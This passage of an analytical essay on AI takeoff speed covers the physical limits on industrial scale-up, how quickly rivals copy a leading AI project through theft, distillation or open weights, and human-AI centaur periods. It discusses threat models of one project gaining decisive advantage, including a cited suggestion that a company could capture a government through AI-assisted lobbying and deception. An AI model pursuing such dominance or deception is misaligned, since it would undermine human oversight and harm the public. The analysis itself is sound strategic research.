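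### How long things take to build

Electricity is the clearest example of delay in 2026, because data centres need a great deal of it and gas turbines, one of the main ways to supply it, take years to arrive. GE Vernova, one of the three big makers of large turbines, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi Power manager put delivery times at up to five years. Siemens Energy gives a shorter wait of about three years, according to EUCI, a training company for the power industry.

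These are waiting times, which differ from the time it takes to make a turbine. Siemens Energy had orders for about 60 gigawatts and expected to deliver 15 or 16 this year, so at that rate its existing orders would take almost four years to fill. S&P Global notes that customers are willing to pay extra for faster delivery. A rich company, a government or an AI with money could therefore move to the front, but only by taking turbines from someone else. Total output grows when the makers and their suppliers add capacity, which they are doing.

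Using other equipment can avoid some of the delay. *The Great Power Up*, a guide from the American law firm Foley & Lardner, gives lead times of two to four years for large turbines and one to three years for piston engines that generate power. It also gives one to three years for large transformers, which a big site usually needs whatever its power source. Connecting to the grid can take longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation.

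Data centres can be built very fast. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus cluster, with 100,000 chips, in Memphis. The company said it had the cluster running in 122 days. It used an empty factory building and brought in mobile gas generators because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. Chip plants take much longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Even in a finished plant, an advanced wafer typically takes about three months to process.

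Colossus is the best example of how determined planners can reduce waiting. They found an existing building and power source, and avoided nearly every queue. But the chips came from plants that had taken years to build. Reusing what exists makes the first steps very fast but speeds up later ones much less, because the stock of empty factories and spare generators runs out.

### Wartime factories and robots

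An AI would need robots to act on the physical world without people, and factories make few of the kinds that would be useful. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that 2025 production was about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most of the robots were for research and marketing. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was doubling about every eight years.

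Denain and Rivière, who work with Epoch AI, ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work. They look at past cases in which demand for a complicated product jumped. The last column of the table below gives their growth rates as doubling times.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
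| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |

The wartime American figures are the most impressive, and they depended heavily on existing industry. Car makers stopped making cars in early 1942 and switched their staff, suppliers and many of their machines to war production. They also built new plants. Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941, but the factory did not reach its peak of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to build up from almost nothing, despite huge government funding.

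Modern factories can be built faster. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but refitting a car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, some 40,000 construction workers and at most about 120,000 staff, which are modest numbers for a large economy.

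Parts are a tighter limit. A precision gearbox called a reducer sits between each motor and joint, turning fast rotation into slower, stronger rotation. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six each. Denain and Rivière expect makers to expand quickly, since reducers need much less precision than chips. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

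Their estimates assume that human managers run the expansion and that robots don't help build robots, so the expansion might be faster with advanced AI. In 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that superintelligence could make it 2 to 10 times as fast as any in the past. He also guesses that converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years, though it might take much longer. Going from 10 million robots a year to a billion a year takes between six and seven doublings, or a little over three years at one doubling every six months.

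In a LessWrong comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*, Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that wartime output of combat aircraft grew tenfold in a year or two and then about doubled each year. He would expect early growth of about tenfold a year for humanoid robots in a similar effort run by people, though he calls these wild guesses. In *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, a million superintelligences convert factories about five times as fast as the wartime precedent. At that speed, Willow Run's three years from the first digging to an aircraft an hour would shrink to about seven months. That is no faster than the quickest refits of existing car plants, so the speedup is more plausible than it looks for one factory. It would be far harder to achieve across thousands of factories that all need the same machine tools.

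All of this requires robots that can do the work. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls data a significant bottleneck. Language models learn from trillions of words already on the internet, whereas robots need recordings of touch, motion and contact with objects, which are slow and expensive to collect. People have also long been overconfident about robots. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* describes how General Motors planned a factory without workers in the 1980s, but the robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers. The world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers.

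The counterargument is that robots have mostly lacked good control. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them, so machines can already do skilled work when they are controlled well. If AI provides that control, simple grippers may be enough for most tasks. In Asterisk's interview, the sceptical Timothy B. Lee points to Waymo's driverless taxis, which basically work but will take years to replace most human-driven taxis. But Waymo expanded in a world where taxis were already plentiful and mistakes had serious consequences. Owners of a robot that pays for itself in weeks would have much more reason to expand quickly.

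### An industry that copies itself

Once robots can do all the work of making robots, growth no longer depends on the supply of workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast such an economy could grow. The calculation uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns.

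In its simplest form, a calculation of this kind solves the equation

x = Ax + gBx

Here x lists every industry's output, A gives the materials and replacement parts each unit of output uses up, and B gives the stock of machines and buildings each unit requires. The growth rate g is the fastest at which all industries can grow together if everything left over goes into new capacity. With a single industry that uses up half its output and needs capital worth 0.72 years of output, g is 0.5/0.72, or about 0.69 a year, so output doubles every year.

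Using the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years including construction time. The present economy can't do this because it lacks the workers to staff extra factories. It therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and spends most of its investment on replacing worn-out capital. Robots are cheap enough to overcome this labour shortage. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

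The estimate seems robust. Robots and chips could cost ten times as much without changing the growth rate significantly. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Binder also assumes no new science and no superintelligence. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, output could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because those freed from other tasks could do the remaining ones.

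The first doubling is much slower, however, because it starts from an economy that makes a lot of consumer goods and few machine tools. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, which fits well with the turbine makers' order books.

The method's weakness is that the tables average over each industry. A single line for machinery can hide one firm that everyone depends on, such as the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The tables show that the economy produces enough steel, power and equipment in total to copy itself in a year, but not that its scarcest machine can be copied that quickly. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to explosive growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive,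 but it leaves physical bottlenecks among the open questions, and Binder's calculation only partly resolves that one.

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* reaches a similar figure and then describes faster stages. AI would begin by directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. This stage doesn't require robots, because a worker given expert instructions through an earpiece can do jobs that used to need years of training. Robot factories would follow, copying themselves about once a year with present technology. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

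*AI 2027* supports its own figure for a robot economy with a calculation about a car factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant probably weighs well under a million tons and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. But a car plant assembles parts from hundreds of suppliers and makes no steel, chips or machine tools. Binder's tables include those suppliers and still give a doubling time of about a year, which makes the rough comparison more believable.

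If the doubling time stayed at a year, physical growth would be exponential and the takeoff would not be scale-free. Whether the doubling time changes depends largely on learning. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles, a pattern called Wright's law. Suppose each doubling of the robot population cut the next doubling time by 20%. After about 11 doublings, which would take less than five years, the doubling time would have fallen from a year to a month and the population would have grown about 2,000-fold.

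A superintelligence would presumably learn more from each robot it built. Learning ten times as much would have the same effect as having built ten times as many robots. On these assumptions, that would roughly halve the doubling time once, and the pattern would then continue as before. The bigger uncertainty is how long the pattern would last. Chips spend three months in a plant, which limits how short the doubling time can get unless someone finds a different way to make them, and nobody has tested a learning curve across a 2,000-fold expansion of the whole economy.

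An economy that doubles every year grows slowly enough for others to watch, but it could still become dominant. A country with a quarter of world output would overtake everyone else combined after about 1.6 doublings if the others didn't grow. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether a leader could outgrow the world this way, and suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology.

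### Biology and molecular machines

Living things already copy themselves much faster than factories could. *AI 2027* imagines an economy that grows as fast as algae, about ten thousand times as fast as today's. If the present economy doubles every twenty years, such an economy would double in less than a day. A reader of *The industrial explosion* proposes breeding something like fruit flies, whose biomass can double every one to three days. They would merge through metamorphosis into large biological robots, which would then build ordinary factories.

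The fruit fly example proves that fast self-copying is physically possible, but it is weaker evidence about industry. Fruit flies need ready-made food, and 30 doublings from one kilogram would produce about a million tons of flies, which would have to eat at least that much. No insect makes steel or computer chips. Designing an animal that assembles factories would also require experiments on living creatures, which take time to grow, as Amodei points out.

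Molecular machines would in theory combine the speed of cells with the materials of industry. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so one would become 68 billion in ten hours. His *Nanosystems* (1992) worked out designs in which stiff, diamond-like parts guide reactive molecules to exact positions. Yudkowsky's 2013 sketch of an AI with molecular factories depends on something like this.

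The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine that built things atom by atom would need a manipulator for each of the many atoms involved in a reaction. Since manipulators also consist of atoms, they wouldn't all fit, and the atoms being moved would stick to them. Drexler replied, in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in 2003, that his designs don't need these manipulators, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the protein factories in cells) already bring molecules together precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon.

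Ribosomes show that Smalley's objection can't hold against every molecular machine. His strongest point was that Drexler needed to explain the chemistry of each step. The physicist Richard Jones raised a more practical difficulty in *Soft Machines* (2004). At the molecular scale, heat constantly shakes every part and surfaces stick to each other, so shrunken gears and bearings are a poor design. Cells use soft, flexible machines that exploit the shaking and stickiness. On this view, molecular machinery is possible, but it will probably look like biology and share many of its limits. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of Drexler's kind of manufacturing, and it called for experiments.

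An AI might be far better at the chemistry than Drexler or his critics, but it would still have to run tests if the performance of such machines depends on properties that nobody has measured. The critics give good reasons to expect a long series of tests. It is unclear how long these would take, but many experiments on molecules last minutes or hours, and laboratories can run thousands at once, so the delay could be much shorter than in medicine. The criticisms make a working replicator within days of superintelligence very unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against one within five years.

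### The range of doubling times

Today's world economy takes about twenty years to double. Forecasts for an automated one are all much faster, but they cover an enormous range:

| Source | What grows | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | All physical output, starting from today's economy | Several years for the first doubling |
| Denain and Rivière | Output of established robot types after a jump in demand | 10–16 months |
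| Binder | A fully automated economy with 2017 methods | About 1 year, or nearly 2 without fossil fuels |
| *The industrial explosion* | Robot factories with present technology | About 1 year |
| *The industrial explosion* | Very small self-copying machines | Days or weeks |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | An economy that grows like algae | Less than a day |

Part of the spread in estimates comes from different starting points. Binder's figure of several years applies to an economy that has yet to build its robots, and his figure of one year applies to the same economy once it has them. The longer figure is the better guide to how soon the world would change after AI matches people, with extra time added for approvals and for organisations that adopt machines slowly. The shorter one is better for estimating how fast an established robot economy could outgrow its rivals.

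Calculations based on existing technology give fairly similar doubling times for that established economy, of one to two years. A doubling time of a few months would require learning curves to continue far beyond their observed range. Doubling in days or weeks would require biological or molecular machines that do the work of industry, and people or the first generation of slow robots would have to carry out the experiments to develop them.

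## Whether a leading project can keep its capabilities to itself

An economy that takes a year to double gives other countries time to copy the technology behind it. The leakage argument depends on whether rivals can copy the leader's capabilities before the leader turns its lead into dominance. If they always can, no singleton forms, however quickly AI improves. A leader that first has to build robot factories would need years to become dominant. One that could disable its rivals' computers or take over a government from within might need only weeks, and most kinds of copying take longer than that.

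### How capabilities spread

Rivals can copy a leading project most easily from its published research. They can read a paper on the day it appears, so this kind of copying speeds up when research does. But the leader can prevent it by choosing not to publish. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that most of China's leading laboratories have published details of their models, and that this openness helps them improve faster. The leading American companies disclose much less.

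Staff who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as a sense of which ideas are worth trying. Much of this movement now helps the leaders. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang writes that higher pay, talented colleagues and better access to compute draw many Chinese researchers to the United States. Even if research runs ten times as fast, people are unlikely to change jobs ten times as often. A departing employee may also understand less of the research if AI systems do most of it.

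In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of the leader's model, so it can begin only once outsiders can use that model. Distillation copies the model's behavior without revealing how the model was built. An open-weight release gives away more, since anyone with enough hardware can run the model and the developer can't take it back. Companies rarely release their best models this way, so open weights mostly spread capabilities that are a few months old.

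Theft of a model's weights, its trained parameters, could be by far the fastest way for capabilities to leak. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection could carry in about 22 hours, though a thief might go more slowly to avoid detection. The time doesn't depend on how much progress went into the model. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) cites a 2024 RAND study for the view that leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state.

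A rival can also make the same discovery independently, and secrecy can't prevent that. Knowing that an approach works helps, because the rival doesn't have to worry that it's a dead end. A rival whose own research is speeding up will rediscover things sooner.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a rival is six months behind when research speeds up tenfold. If copying still takes six months, the leader makes 60 months of progress at the old pace before the rival reaches the leader's current position. If copying also speeds up tenfold, the rival gets there in about 18 days, so the lead is still worth only six months of progress at the old pace.

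In general, the value of a lead is the pace of research multiplied by the copying delay. The middle case in the table assumes, for illustration, that copying speeds up by the square root of the speed-up in research.

| Pace of research | Copying still takes six months | Copying speeds up by the square root | Copying speeds up as much as research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the old pace | 5 years | 1.6 years | 6 months |
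| 60 times | 30 years | 3.9 years | 6 months |
| 100 times | 50 years | 5 years | 6 months |

### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake he found in it

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) relied on the case in which copying barely speeds up. He was answering people who thought a gradual takeoff shared by many projects would prevent any one of them from dominating. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

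Kokotajlo said he was no historian but felt fairly confident that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, he argued, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times as fast.

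Hanson would object that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that the leader doesn't need to, because every project can use the public ideas and the leader also has its own secret ones. It can therefore stay ahead of each rival even though the others together discover far more.

The leader would still have to keep its secrets for long enough. Kokotajlo thought it could, because he expected people and institutions to work much as they do now, with leaks and spying only a little more frequent. He also expected that the leader would not have to sell its innovations quickly, since investors and parent companies had already funded AI laboratories through years of losses. England failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought a whole economy would leak much more than one company. Even in a gradual takeoff,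 he saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate.

He wrote that a six-month lead would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution, but this is too high. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

By January 2021 Kokotajlo had found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

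Suppose, for example, that a follower gains 90 ideas a year and the leader has 90 that the follower lacks, so the lead is one year. If research everywhere then becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 900 ideas a year, all of them public, and the 90-idea lead shrinks to 37 days. If the leader also finds another 100 ideas a year that it keeps secret, the gap after a year is 190 ideas, or 77 days. At that rate, the leader would need about eight years to rebuild a one-year lead.

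By Kokotajlo's historical standard, the leader needs to be 30 years ahead at the old pace of progress or three years ahead at the new one. Either lead amounts to 2,700 ideas, and the leader started with 90. A general speed-up doesn't close that gap unless the number of ideas the leader keeps secret also grows.

In this example the leader makes only 10% of its discoveries itself, the share Kokotajlo used in his own explanation. The outcome is very different if both projects keep everything secret and learn nothing from each other. He compares them to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A follower that is always a year behind would lack 900 ideas at the faster pace, ten times as many as before.

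The correction therefore matters most if the leader gets most of its progress from public research. That was a reasonable assumption for AI in 2021, but it is less reasonable for companies that now keep most of their methods secret and increasingly use their own AI systems to find new ones. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress is secret. Kokotajlo still thought a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

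Christiano partly agreed. He thought a major country could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it could gain control of the government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, and perhaps some deception. That would take much less than a 30-year lead in weapons, so the historical standard may be too demanding.

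### The atomic bomb and other races

The best-documented theft of a strategic technology is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were Soviet spies, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

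Having two sources reassured Soviet scientists that the design was not an American trick. It was also the easiest design for them to use. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the poorer ore left to the Soviet Union was much better suited to making plutonium than a uranium bomb. The stolen information thus weakened the allies' attempt to control materials.

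Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government chose to disclose some of what it knew in the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve. American officials thought the Soviet Union would learn most of the contents anyway, and they hoped that one authorised account would discourage thousands of former employees from talking.

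Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. By that estimate, spying cut the Soviet delay behind the United States from about six or seven years to four. Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, though he accepts that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* agrees with Holloway, arguing that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

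Kokotajlo argued from the same history that secrets can last, since the Soviet Union needed four years to catch up even with spies inside the project. But most of the work on the American bomb went into producing uranium and plutonium, and anyone with the drawings still had to build the industry to do that. A stolen AI model, by contrast, works as soon as the thief loads it onto enough suitable chips.

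Stolen weights would also include some things that spies usually can't take. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that research taste, the ability to choose promising problems, is hard to steal because experts can't fully put it into words. It also predicts that spying will matter less if AI progress comes mainly from scaling up known methods. Both points apply much more to stolen ideas than to stolen models. If an AI system has good research taste, anyone who steals its weights gets that taste, along with the benefit of the compute used to train it.

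Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares several other races for strategic technologies, mostly between the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, early 1958 | 4 months |
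| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Some of the short gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was not a true two-stage hydrogen bomb; the Soviet Union first tested one in 1955. The first American in space made only a suborbital flight, and no American orbited the Earth until February 1962. The runners-up were also superpowers with large programmes of their own, whereas China, which came third in human spaceflight, launched its first astronaut 42 years after the Soviet Union.

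Two well-funded rivals are typically a few months to five years apart. That gap was short compared with the time it took to turn any of these technologies into an advantage, but it would be dangerous in a takeoff that lasts one year. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't use them to establish a singleton. That was partly a choice, though, and another leader might choose differently.

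### How far behind today's followers are

Open-weight models give the clearest measurements, because anyone can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days, because the lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model.

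The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the day it was released and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

Other methods mostly give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average lag of four months since January in its latest overall estimate, from May 2026. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

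Tests with published questions probably make the followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, so the private benchmarks probably measure the gap more accurately.

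Estimates for Chinese models are similar. Mahmood, citing Epoch AI, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. Wang puts the current American lead at six to nine months.

These lags give a rough test of whether copying has sped up as much as research. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at around three months. METR's estimates imply that progress has since become 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic, or 1.4 times as fast when all developers are included. If copying had sped up equally, the lag would have fallen to about two months or less. Instead, Epoch AI reported a four-month lag in May, which equals 5.6 to 7.6 months of progress at the old pace, about twice the earlier lag.

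This suggests that copying has not kept up, as Kokotajlo assumed in 2019. But the evidence is weak. A change from three months to four could easily be noise, and Raschka's figures show the gap at release narrowing, from 95 days for Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, to 64 days for K3.1 Pro.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates compare publicly available models, but companies finish and use models before releasing them, and some models are never released. Parrack mentions a model whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 over safety concerns. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

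Suppose the leader uses its best model internally for four months before releasing it. An open-weight model that is three months behind the released model is then seven months behind the leader's best internal one. If research were running at ten times its earlier pace, those seven months would equal almost six years of progress at the earlier pace. Followers can also hold back their best models, which would make the true gap smaller, and nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

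During an intelligence explosion, the leader would have strong reasons to keep its best model secret. The model might be worth more as a researcher than as a product, and selling access would let rivals distil it. The company would lose revenue, but it could still sell older models or rely on investors, as Kokotajlo expected. Today's lags measure how quickly rivals follow models that are on sale, so they may be a poor guide to how quickly rivals could match a secret one.

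Secrecy would do less to protect the leader's advantage over its closest rivals, which may be other companies in the same country. These rivals have similar chips, employ people with the same training and often pursue the same ideas. A company that is eight months ahead of every open-weight model could be only weeks ahead of its nearest competitor.

### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from these models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount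 of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

China rejected the accusations the next day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and the ministry urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard. The Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

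The two governments disagree more about whether distillation is wrong and how much of the narrower gap it explains than about whether it happens. The advisory doesn't settle how much it explains. It also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by the middle of 2025, which is puzzling because GPT-5 came out that August. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

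The best Chinese models have been a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a regular cycle of copying and release explains such a steady lag better than independent innovation does. But we would also expect a steady lag if both sides were improving at similar rates, just as Kokotajlo's two cars stay the same number of seconds apart although neither copies the other. The steady lag therefore can't show how much of the Chinese progress is copied.

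If distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, the leakage argument is weaker than the short lags suggest, because a company that depends on the answers of a rival's model falls behind when the rival stops selling access. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. This is true only of a company that does nothing else, since one that also does good research could overtake the leader. If distillation is one factor among several, Chinese companies could probably keep up better with a secret model, provided they had enough chips.

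### What a rival can do without enough chips

China has much less compute than the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the chips in operation are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

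Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028. One constraint is the supply of chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer and less powerful chips.

Chinese companies have made up for some of this by renting chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 capacity is about twelve times Horinger's and nearly as large as Colossus 2's.

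The forecast predates an American rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule's effect on access will depend on how strictly the government enforces it. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, argues that access to chips and distillation will largely determine the size of the American lead in 2028.

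Compute matters most if a rival steals the leader's model. Parrack regards the American research lead of a few months as nearly illusory, because theft or distillation could erase much of it overnight. He thinks the real advantage is having about nine times as much compute, which nobody can copy over a network. After a theft, the rival country would have equally capable AI, but the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

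The leader could also do research faster. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, even after a complete theft, the leader would pull ahead again each month by almost a month of the rival's progress.

The gap would grow much faster if the self-improvement loop accelerated. On the simplified version of Solomonoff's curve, the leader reaches an asymptote after four years. If a rival starts with the same model but its loop runs 1.9 times more slowly, then after 3.75 years the leader will have doubled its capability four times and the rival not quite once. A single theft at the start would therefore not keep the two sides level.

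Repeated theft might keep a rival close to the leader. If the rival stole the leader's newest model every six months, and growth were not accelerating, it would never be more than about five and a half months behind at its own pace. As growth neared an asymptote, the rival would have to steal more and more often to stay that close. The leader could also use AI to improve its security, which might prevent any theft after the first.

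Superior numbers don't guarantee dominance either. In 1950 the Soviet Union had a handful of atomic bombs and the United States had about 300. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Stalin nevertheless supported the North Korean invasion of the South, partly because he believed the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. The Americans intervened anyway, but even a small arsenal was a serious obstacle to controlling the Soviet Union itself.

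A small nuclear arsenal can deter a stronger country, because a single bomb that gets through can destroy a city. A country with a ninth of the leader's compute might likewise have enough AI to deter an attack. Parrack expects numbers to matter more with AI, since the United States could field several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. Whether the nuclear comparison holds depends on whether AI makes attack or defence easier, and that could differ between cyberwarfare, biological weapons and conventional war.

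## How long human-AI teams stay ahead of AI alone

The rival companies and countries compared so far are already teams of people and AI systems. The centaur argument depends on what the people contribute and how long they will keep contributing it.

In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit, Hadshar and colleagues (2023) expect many AI transitions at different times rather than a single one. Each field starts in a human period, when people clearly outperform AI. It may then enter a cyborg period, their name for the centaur period, and later an AI period, when people contribute nothing useful or get in the way. In 2023 they put high-level decisions in organisations in the human period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and chess, Go and shogi in the AI period. Some fields may never reach the AI period, and others may skip the cyborg period.

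A comment under the essay suggests telling the periods apart by the best way to spend a project's $1,000 budget. In the human period, the best plan spends all of it on human labour. In the centaur period, the best plan buys both human labour and AI, even if the price of either changes tenfold. In the AI period, moving even one dollar from AI to people makes the result worse. On this test, a field can leave the centaur period because AI has become very cheap, even if people could still add a little.

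AI research is the most important field for takeoff speed. A centaur period in law could last for decades without delaying the next AI model.

The centaur argument also conflates the claim that human-AI teams perform best with the claim that AI can't do the research without people. Only the second claim, if true, would slow a takeoff. Suppose AI systems working alone make ten discoveries a week and a team makes twelve. A company in a hurry will use the team, so research will go faster than it would with AI alone, and the company can drop the people whenever they start to hold it back. Now suppose that every discovery needs a person's judgement and the company's staff can judge only twelve a week. Then a thousand times as much AI labour would still yield only twelve discoveries a week.

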